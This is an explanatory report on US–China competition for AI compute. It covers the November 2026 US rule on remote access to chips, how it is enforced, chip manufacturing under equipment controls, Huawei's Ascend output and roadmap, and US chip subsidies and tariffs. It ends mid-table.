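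The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China to have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, up from 4.6 million in October 2026, as ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. The total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented through foreign clouds. The rented chips would account for 2.8 million, or nearly a third.

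| Estimate | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| King | Rented abroad, spring 2026 | Probably about 670,000, at most 9 million |
| ChinaTalk, cited by King | Rented abroad | About 1 million |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | Rented abroad, 2026 | 1 million |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | Rented abroad, end of 2027 | 2.8 million |

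The estimates for rented compute in 2026 agree fairly well, but they may draw on the same few press reports. The forecast for 2027 is much less certain. In it, rentals almost triple in about a year. It came out a few weeks before the United States changed the rules, so it is best read as an estimate of what China stood to gain if renting had stayed legal. The institute also expects American designs to make up about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million. If nearly all the rented chips are American, about 2.9 million American chips would be inside China by one route or another.

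### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it binds companies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence" where other documents use "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology.

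The rule controls the chips that go into data centres and leaves most of BIS's old position on cloud services unchanged. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. BIS reviews applications case by case. If an operator installs chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, it needs a licence at that point.

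A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres share their work over a network as a single system. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator can rent up to 757 of them to Chinese companies (11,984,824 TPP) without exceeding the threshold. With B200s the limit is 333 chips, which is fewer than five racks.

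That is very little for training, since training the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier on 757 H200s would take almost four years. It is more useful for running a finished model. A server with eight H200s has enough memory for that model, and 757 chips would fill 94 servers. The Tencent deal in Japan, at 540 million TPP, is 45 times the limit. Even with Nvidia's quota of 51% non-Chinese use, a large operator would be far over the limit, since 49% of a data centre with 10,000 B200s is about 176 million TPP.

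Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick the videos or products people are shown, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the largest of these.

Under a separate requirement aimed at diversion, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Japan is not on this list, but the data-centre requirement applies there, as it does everywhere.

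| Transaction | Licence before | Licence now |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator imports 5,000 B200s for Malaysian customers | No | Yes |
| Microsoft imports the same chips to Malaysia for non-Chinese customers | No | No, but the exporter must report it |
| A Japanese operator imports 5,000 B200s to rent to a Chinese AI company | No | Yes |
| A Japanese operator imports 300 B200s to rent to a Chinese AI company | No | No (10.8 million TPP) |

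The new rule also makes it harder for a Chinese design company to order advanced chips from a foreign foundry by describing them as unrestricted. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that a logic chip made on an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip unless its maker can show otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a place to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence.

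Finally, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster. Without that reach, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a data centre in Japan could have fallen outside American law, and therefore outside the new requirement.

### The dispute behind the rule

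The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but its official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats this as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent taking over the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. The rule came days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

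Part of the quarrel was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government was investigating for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Megaspeed has denied breaking US export rules. Press reports summarised by Rhodium Group allege that Commerce paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed an Entity List designation for months while Bessent and others pressed for one. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the list on 23 November. A listing is an administrative decision that BIS can make without first proving its case in court. Renting compute to Chinese customers was lawful at the time, but Megaspeed would have broken the law if, for example, it had passed chips on to China, or if it had a Chinese parent company and had bought the chips without a licence.

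The affair became public within a week of the 3 November midterm elections, in which the Democrats won Congress. Jensen Huang, long the best-known opponent of tighter controls, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive at the board's request. He was back in the job by 4 December, but Nanos and colleagues expect the political change to last, citing Congress's concern about smuggling. The rule went through while Nvidia was in a weak position to oppose it.

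### Whether BIS can enforce it

BIS has few people to check on data centres abroad. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It therefore relies on exporters and operators to vet their customers. The legal test is "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask. Even a careful seller may fail to find the ultimate parent behind a chain of new companies in several countries. The recommender exemption is also hard to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos and train language models. An operator that doesn't inspect its tenants' work must rely on what they say they are running.

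Large rentals are probably easier to police than smuggling. A billion-dollar contract involves lenders, server makers and a cloud company with a reputation to protect, and all of them want to keep buying Nvidia's chips. They reacted quickly to the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a South Korean newspaper, that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Banks put loans on hold, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. These companies acted because the rule might apply to them, though few can have been certain that it did.

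Smugglers already risk prison, so another licence requirement will not deter many of them. It could even bring them more business, since customers who can no longer rent may turn to the black market. The asking price for B300 servers rose between 9 and 26 November, which is consistent with this, but two news reports are weak evidence of a trend.

The rule's text also leaves gaps. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. Chips spread out this way would be workable for serving users, though poor for training a large model. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. It also does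 not seem to stop a non-Chinese company from running a Chinese model for its own customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps those models spread.

Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States effectively closed off remote access and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences, the installed compute in the United States would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use in 2027, instead of 6 times. The November rule alone would have a smaller effect, because the estimate combines all three measures.

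### Chips that report their location

One proposal against smuggling is to check chips' locations remotely. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored on it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Network congestion can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to extract the key or stop the chip from replying, and a missing reply would be a sign of possible smuggling.

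Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for checking a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features and back doors, and compulsory checks would give Chinese customers another reason to buy from Huawei. The checks also wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because rented chips stay where their owners report them to be.

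### The bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. It would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate version, S. 3519, has two Republican and two Democratic backers, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but it was still not law in early December. If the bill does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again in the new, Democratic-led Congress.

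This bill still has a purpose despite the November rule. BIS can currently regulate the sale or transfer of a chip, which gives it strong authority over new shipments. Its authority is weaker over chips that have been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024 and serve the same Chinese tenant as before, because nobody is exporting anything. This may be why the penalty for missing the 90-day deadline is a threat to restrict future exports. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects as "significant but contestable". An operator that followed BIS's published advice from 2009 and 2014 would have a good argument in court.

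### Objections from industry and the affected countries

Huang and others in the industry argue that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips, when the United States could have kept it dependent on American ones. The argument is stronger for renting chips than for selling them, because a company that rents has to renew each year and the supplier can cut it off. But Beijing has pursued self-reliance whether Washington was strict or lenient, and it held back the H200s that Washington had approved. Chinese companies also used rented chips to train models that compete with American ones, so any dependence the United States gained came with stronger competition.

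Data-centre operators' more immediate complaint is that some of them signed five- to seven-year contracts when the business was legal, borrowed against the income, and now have 90 days to obtain a licence that BIS may refuse. Supporters of the rule can answer that Washington had discussed this gap publicly for years and that the Diffusion Rule gave clear warning in January 2025. That answer is less persuasive for contracts signed after May 2025, when Washington announced that it was dropping the Diffusion Rule.

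The five countries on the diversion list can object that the rule favours American companies over local ones. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for each purchase, while Microsoft can import the same chips for a site next door. The Carnegie Endowment notes that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, so they stand to gain from their competitors' delays. Malaysia can add that it has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. In Washington's defence, American courts can reach an American parent company but often can't reach a small local importer, and customs figures do show expensive servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia. Still, the rule asks a lot of governments that broke no American law by hosting Chinese tenants, because it threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries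 that tolerate evasion.

Washington could instead let Chinese companies keep renting chips, but only from the big American cloud companies, which could watch for forbidden uses and cut off customers. Rhodium Group tested this as a deal Trump might make with Beijing. It found that the American lead in compute would shrink from a peak of 7 times in 2027 to 5 times by 2030, or to 3 times if China also expanded its own chip production.

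## How China makes AI chips without the best machines

Tighter rules on renting and smuggling chips make Chinese AI companies more dependent on chips made in China. Huawei designs most of these chips, and SMIC manufactures most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's projected output of 23 million H100-equivalents that year. Foreign controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory explain much of the difference.

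### What the equipment and memory controls leave open

No Chinese chipmaker has a production EUV machine, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML would need to export one. ASML is allowed to sell China only older DUV models, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Since October 2022, US rules have also required a licence for equipment going to Chinese fabs that make advanced memory or logic chips at 16 nm and below, and have restricted Americans from helping those fabs. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's better DUV machines that September.

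Many of these controls depend on what a factory makes. A Chinese fab may import an etching machine to make 28 nm chips for cars, but the same machine could process 7 nm wafers in another building. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US controls six months late or never, and that Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of machines. Neither country had matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted tool could still reach China through a third country. ASML could also still ship its NXT:1980, a DUV model capable of 7 nm production, even to some SMIC plants.

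The United States added HBM to its export controls in December 2024. It limited memory bandwidth per square millimetre of the stack, and every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit. The limit applies to HBM shipped separately, but memory already mounted beside a processor counts as part of the chip, so the H20 was not affected. The controls on machines for stacking memory have gaps. Lam Research cannot freely sell China its tools for etching the vertical channels, but Tokyo Electron can freely sell its own, and Epoch AI lists most of the machines that bond one die to another as uncontrolled.

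### Printing fine lines with DUV light

ASML's best DUV machines can print lines about 76 nm apart in one exposure, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. EUV light, with its shorter wavelength, brings that down to about 26 nm. The tightest wires in SMIC's newest process, called N+3, are 32.5 nm apart, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* SMIC gets there with DUV machines through self-aligned quadruple patterning, which turns each printed line into four:

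1. A DUV machine prints lines 130 nm apart, well within its range, in a material that the factory will later remove.
2. Another machine coats the whole surface with a thin film, including both sides of every line.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces and then removes the original lines. A thin wall remains where each side used to be, so there are now twice as many lines, 65 nm apart.
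4. The factory coats and etches again, using these walls as the starting lines. The result is four times as many lines as it printed, 32.5 nm apart.
5. Further exposures cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps, and a final etch transfers the pattern into the layer below.

An EUV machine could print such a layer in one or two exposures. According to heise online, SMIC now exposes some layers up to four times. Each extra exposure takes machine time that could have gone to another wafer. The process also creates more chances for error. The thickness of the film sets the spacing of the lines, so an uneven coating produces uneven wires, and the cuts have to line up with the wires to within a few nanometres.

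The method produces dense chips. The technology blog KOCPC reports that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV for several layers. SMIC also saved space by using fewer fins per transistor and placing electrical contacts directly over the gates, which Tom's Hardware says made the process more complicated and riskier for yield. Some coverage noted that N+3's tightest wires are closer together than the 36 nm spacing in Intel's newest processors. Ahmad and Wagner themselves call this a cherry-picked measure, and Intel can use wider spacing because it delivers power through the back of the wafer.

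TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, a laboratory analysis of a Huawei phone processor, found that SMIC's N+3 process falls well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that the processor is also much less power-efficient than its foreign rivals. Nvidia's Rubin chips, made on TSMC's 3 nm process, have about twice the transistor density of chips made on N+3.

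### Why large chips suffer most

AI chips need large dies, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly, the share of dies that work is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each. That implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, which gives the following results for a standard 300 mm wafer:

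| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 (each of two) | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C (each of two) | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

A wafer would therefore yield enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. This is probably why Huawei made the dies of its 2026 chip so much smaller, even though that left less silicon for arithmetic. It also explains why SMIC gave much of its advanced capacity to phone processors in 2025.

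### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Huawei at first avoided much of this problem by getting its dies from TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but TSMC made them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and in 2024 one of those dies was found inside a Huawei Ascend chip. Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company through which Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

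Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei received this way. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that they were enough for 800,000 of the single-die Ascend 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. The $500 million figure is consistent with that count. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, it buys 50,000 wafers, which have room for 4 million dies of this size. About 73% of those dies would have had to work, which is plausible for a process TSMC had been running since 2018.

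The HBM came mostly from Samsung, and most of it arrived legally. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. China obtained about 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues also allege that distributors later got around the ban by shipping HBM attached to non-working chips, from which buyers in China could remove the memory.

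### How many chips China can make

Output depends on whichever runs out first, working dies or memory:

chips per year = packaging yield × the smaller of

- 12 × wafers per month × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip
- memory stacks per year ÷ stacks per chip

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Huawei gets 43% of that capacity and its rival Cambricon 11%, according to *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. If Huawei uses half of its share for AI chips and the rest for phones, it has 12,900 wafers a month for AI chips, each with room for 143 Ascend 950 dies. At the table's 35% die yield and a 75% packaging yield, those wafers would be enough for 2.9 million chips a year.

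The memory supply limits China to far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 there will be enough Chinese-made HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, and enough smuggled HBM for another 80,000. The other version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, uses slower memory similar to that in phones and laptops, and Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of them. That makes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, and 430,000 910Cs with leftover foreign memory bring the total to 1.5 million chips.

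| Die yield | Ascend 950s the wafers allow | Output with Chinese HBM only | Output with all current memory sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830,000 | 240,000 | 830,000 |
| 20% | 1.7 million | 240,000 | 1.07 million |
| 35% | 2.9 million | 240,000 | 1.07 million |
| 50% | 4.2 million | 240,000 | 1.07 million |

Once the yield passes about 13%, better manufacturing at SMIC adds no chips unless Huawei also gets more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Doubling the supply of Chinese HBM would double the number of chips in the third column.

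Not everyone thinks memory is the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, emphasise the shortage of wafers. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure includes its older processes. The estimate also assumes that half of Huawei's wafers go to AI chips. If only a quarter do and the yield is 20%, the wafer limit drops to 830,000, below the memory limit. Both shortages could exist at once, with Huawei short of HBM and smaller designers short of capacity at SMIC.

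### Chinese memory and a Chinese EUV machine

China's best hope for HBM is CXMT, its largest memory maker. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds perhaps a tenth as much. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best from South Korea.

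Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it for one part of the work. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. It then writes the answer one token at a time and has to read its parameters again for each step, so this stage depends more on fast memory. Huawei uses the 950PR, with 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, for the first stage and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which has 4 terabytes a second and handles the second.

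Huawei says it designed the memory for both chips itself, but The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) notes that the company has given few details about production. The memory still has to be made in a factory, and CXMT is the most likely supplier.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Adding smuggled HBM equal to ten times the Chinese supply would raise this to 11%, but would require smuggling more than $40 billion of memory in a year. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be enough for 12–18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would still make about seven times as many even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

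A Chinese EUV machine would help SMIC more than it would help China's memory makers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial production, although China already knows that the approach works. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines of this kind until after 2030. Until then, SMIC would be limited to roughly 5 nm-class processes, and it would need still more patterning steps to go further.

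### Huawei's roadmap of September 2026

At its annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, Huawei announced earlier release dates for its next chips. The Ascend 960DT, for training models and generating answers, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). The 960PR, for processing prompts, is due in the third quarter, one quarter earlier than planned. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and says each generation will have double the computing power of the last.

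The new cluster, the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, links up to 4,096 chips and performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 8 bits, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026). That is about 1.95 × 10¹⁵ per chip, almost exactly the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei had planned in its 2025 roadmap to release a cluster of 15,488 chips at the end of 2027, with the same speed per chip, as Converge Digest reported at the time. So Huawei moved the chip to an earlier date without making it faster, and the first cluster announced for it is about a quarter of the size originally planned. Similarly, Huawei planned the Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips, but the working machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

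Demand for Huawei's AI chips is high. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, telling customers that components are scarce.

Later that month Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei conceded that reliable figures for Nvidia's share were hard to get. The claim is believable, because Nvidia's licensed sales to China have been small and irregular, and ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) had already reported in June that Chinese companies led by Huawei were overtaking Nvidia there. But we can learn little from it about the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers.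 Xu also admitted that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand even in China, so it will supply only a few customers abroad for now.

### Trading electricity for chip quality

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. In September 2025, it said it would meet China's long-term demand by building large clusters of chips made on the process nodes "practically available" to the mainland. It based this plan on its CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Customers had installed more than 1,000 clusters of 910Cs by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

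| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 × 10¹⁵ | 180 × 10¹⁵ |
| Power | about 560 kW | 132 kW |
| Power per 10¹⁵ operations per second | 1.9 kW | 0.7 kW |

The CloudMatrix cluster does 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the Blackwell rack but, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, uses more than four times the electricity. To match one Blackwell rack, Huawei would need about 230 chips and an extra 204 kilowatts. At an assumed 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $107,000 a year, which is small compared with the rack's $3.9 million price. A country with plenty of power can easily supply that electricity. Supplying the 230 chips is harder, because each one uses dies and HBM that China has trouble making.

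Large clusters also have to move data over longer distances. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a cluster. Chips far apart share links, so software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips. For the 960E, Huawei has replaced 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 of its own design, placed close to the chips. It says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

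In Huawei's own simulation, a 100,000-chip cluster built from 4,096-chip units used 2.75 times as much of its theoretical speed in training as one built from eight-chip servers. Eight-chip servers are a weak comparison, though, because Nvidia sells racks of 72 chips. Huawei also hasn't published the measurements of communication speed between distant chips that outsiders would need to judge its design.

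### Can Huawei catch up?

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks China cannot make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In an interview published as ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in autumn 2025, he argued that total computing power is what counts, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the quality of each. He generously assumed that Huawei could connect its chips without any loss. But he said a rack that holds 15,000 chips gives China little advantage if it can fill only four such racks.

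McGuire expected Nvidia to make 7–8 million chips in 2027, with its best chip 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match their combined computing power. Even if 30% of the dies and 75% of the packages worked, making that many would take 11 million wafers. SMIC is expected to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, or just under 1 million a year, for all its customers.

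Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times, says the "effective gap is narrowing" partly because of Huawei's packaging, optical networking and software. Memory bandwidth, which matters for generating answers, offers some support for this view. Huawei's 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI assumed that it cost half as much, which would make them equal in bandwidth per dollar. If the 60% price rise came on top of the assumed $20,000, however, the 950DT now offers less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

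The two sides also start from different production figures:

| | McGuire, autumn 2025 | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend output, 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | About 800,000 (Patel and colleagues; Epoch AI) |
| Ascend output, 2026 | 600,000 | 1.5 million (Epoch AI) |
| First Ascend to match the H100 | End of 2027 | First quarter of 2027 (Huawei) |
| Nvidia's lead per chip, 2027 | 26 times | 17.5 times (Epoch AI) |

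The US Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was the lowest, and it now looks too low. More than 1,000 CloudMatrix clusters of 384 chips each would contain at least 384,000 910Cs, and Huawei also sells the chips in other ways. Commerce may have meant only chips with SMIC dies, in which case the TSMC dies would explain much of the difference.

McGuire was therefore probably too pessimistic about how many chips Huawei could make and somewhat too pessimistic about when. His conclusion still holds, because even with the higher production figures, Nvidia makes about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, and its lead per chip is growing. Chan's argument is about how much useful work a finished system does, which could improve without Huawei making more chips. The best evidence of such an improvement would be Chinese labs choosing Ascends to train their leading models. DeepSeek and others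 still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips more for running finished models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but returned to Nvidia chips after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a training run.

For the years after 2030, Huawei is relying on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei is using it first in phone processors and plans to bring it to the Ascend line in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked chips made on a much finer process. China has experienced packaging companies and can still import most of the bonding machines. The difficulty is again yield, because both layers have to work. If Huawei could not test the dies before bonding them, then at the defect rate assumed earlier, about half of stacked phone processors would work,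 but only 12% of stacks made from dies the size of the Ascend 950's would.

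## How both governments pay for and steer chip production

China will be short of memory and working dies until it has better factories, and Beijing is paying to build them. Washington is also paying for factories, because nearly all the advanced chips that American companies design are made in Taiwan. The two governments use the same four tools. Grants and tax credits lower the cost of building a fab. State shareholdings give the government part of a company in return for its money. Tariffs make imported chips more expensive. Pressure on buyers, such as a procurement rule or a call from a regulator, creates demand for domestic chips.

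### Grants, tax credits and a share of Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for building factories. Intel won the largest grant, up to $7.9 billion, ahead of TSMC with $6.6 billion, Micron with about $6.2 billion and Samsung with $4.7 billion. The Commerce Department pays in instalments as companies reach agreed milestones.

The act also created a tax credit for 25% of what a company spends on a chip plant and its equipment, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. The credit matters more than the grants. On a $20 billion fab it is worth $7 billion, more than TSMC's grant for three fabs. Under the 2025 law, it covers only plants whose construction begins by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, and may have timed the start to qualify for the credit.

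The results so far are uneven. TSMC and Intel both make advanced chips in new Arizona fabs. But Intel's first fab in Ohio, originally due in 2025, has slipped to 2030 or 2031. Samsung slowed work on its plant in Taylor, Texas, until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025. Intel and Samsung both had trouble finding customers, a problem that construction grants do little to solve.

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's subsidies into shares. It used $5.7 billion in grants it had not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a military chip programme to buy 433 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company. The government has no board seat and votes with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling its factories.

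The deal gave Intel no new money, since Washington had already promised the $8.9 billion, and it released Intel from most of its milestones. Supporters say taxpayers should share in any gains, but the deal also gave the government a reason to steer other companies' orders towards Intel. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that Intel and Samsung need orders most. Designers need years to get a chip working on a new foundry's process, so each has good reason to stay with TSMC, even though all would benefit from a second strong supplier.

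### The chip tariff and the agreement with Taiwan

In August 2025 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies building factories in the United States. The 25% tariff that followed in January 2026 was much narrower and applies mainly to H200s and similar chips on their way to China. It exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups and research, so it does almost nothing to protect American fabs. The White House said a broader tariff might follow.

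The threat of a broader tariff gave Washington leverage. Under an agreement announced the same month, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, and Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes a second $250 billion as "additional Taiwan investment", but it consists of credit guarantees from Taiwan's government, which may not lead to that much construction.

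The agreement also exempts Taiwanese companies that build American fabs from some future chip tariffs. While a company is building a fab, it can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity tariff-free. Once the fab is running, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company building for 30,000 wafers a month could import 75,000 a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards, and it could raise its allowance again by starting another fab. These quotas have little effect unless Washington imposes broader chip tariffs.

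The Commerce Department credits the agreement for TSMC's decision in July 2026 to invest another $100 billion in Arizona. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, instead cited demand from American customers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported in January that those customers had already persuaded TSMC to speed up its second Arizona fab. Both explanations are probably right, because demand explains why TSMC is building so many fabs, while tariffs and tax credits help explain why some of them are in Arizona, where they cost more to run.

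### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, more than four times the company's worldwide capital budget for 2026. When Wei mentioned an additional $100 billion at the December groundbreaking, Trump added it to the total and announced $365 billion. TSMC then said this was the same $100 billion it had announced in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), but the White House stood by the higher figure.

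TSMC's investment in Arizona is meant to pay for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). One of the fabs is producing chips.

| Arizona fab | Process | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
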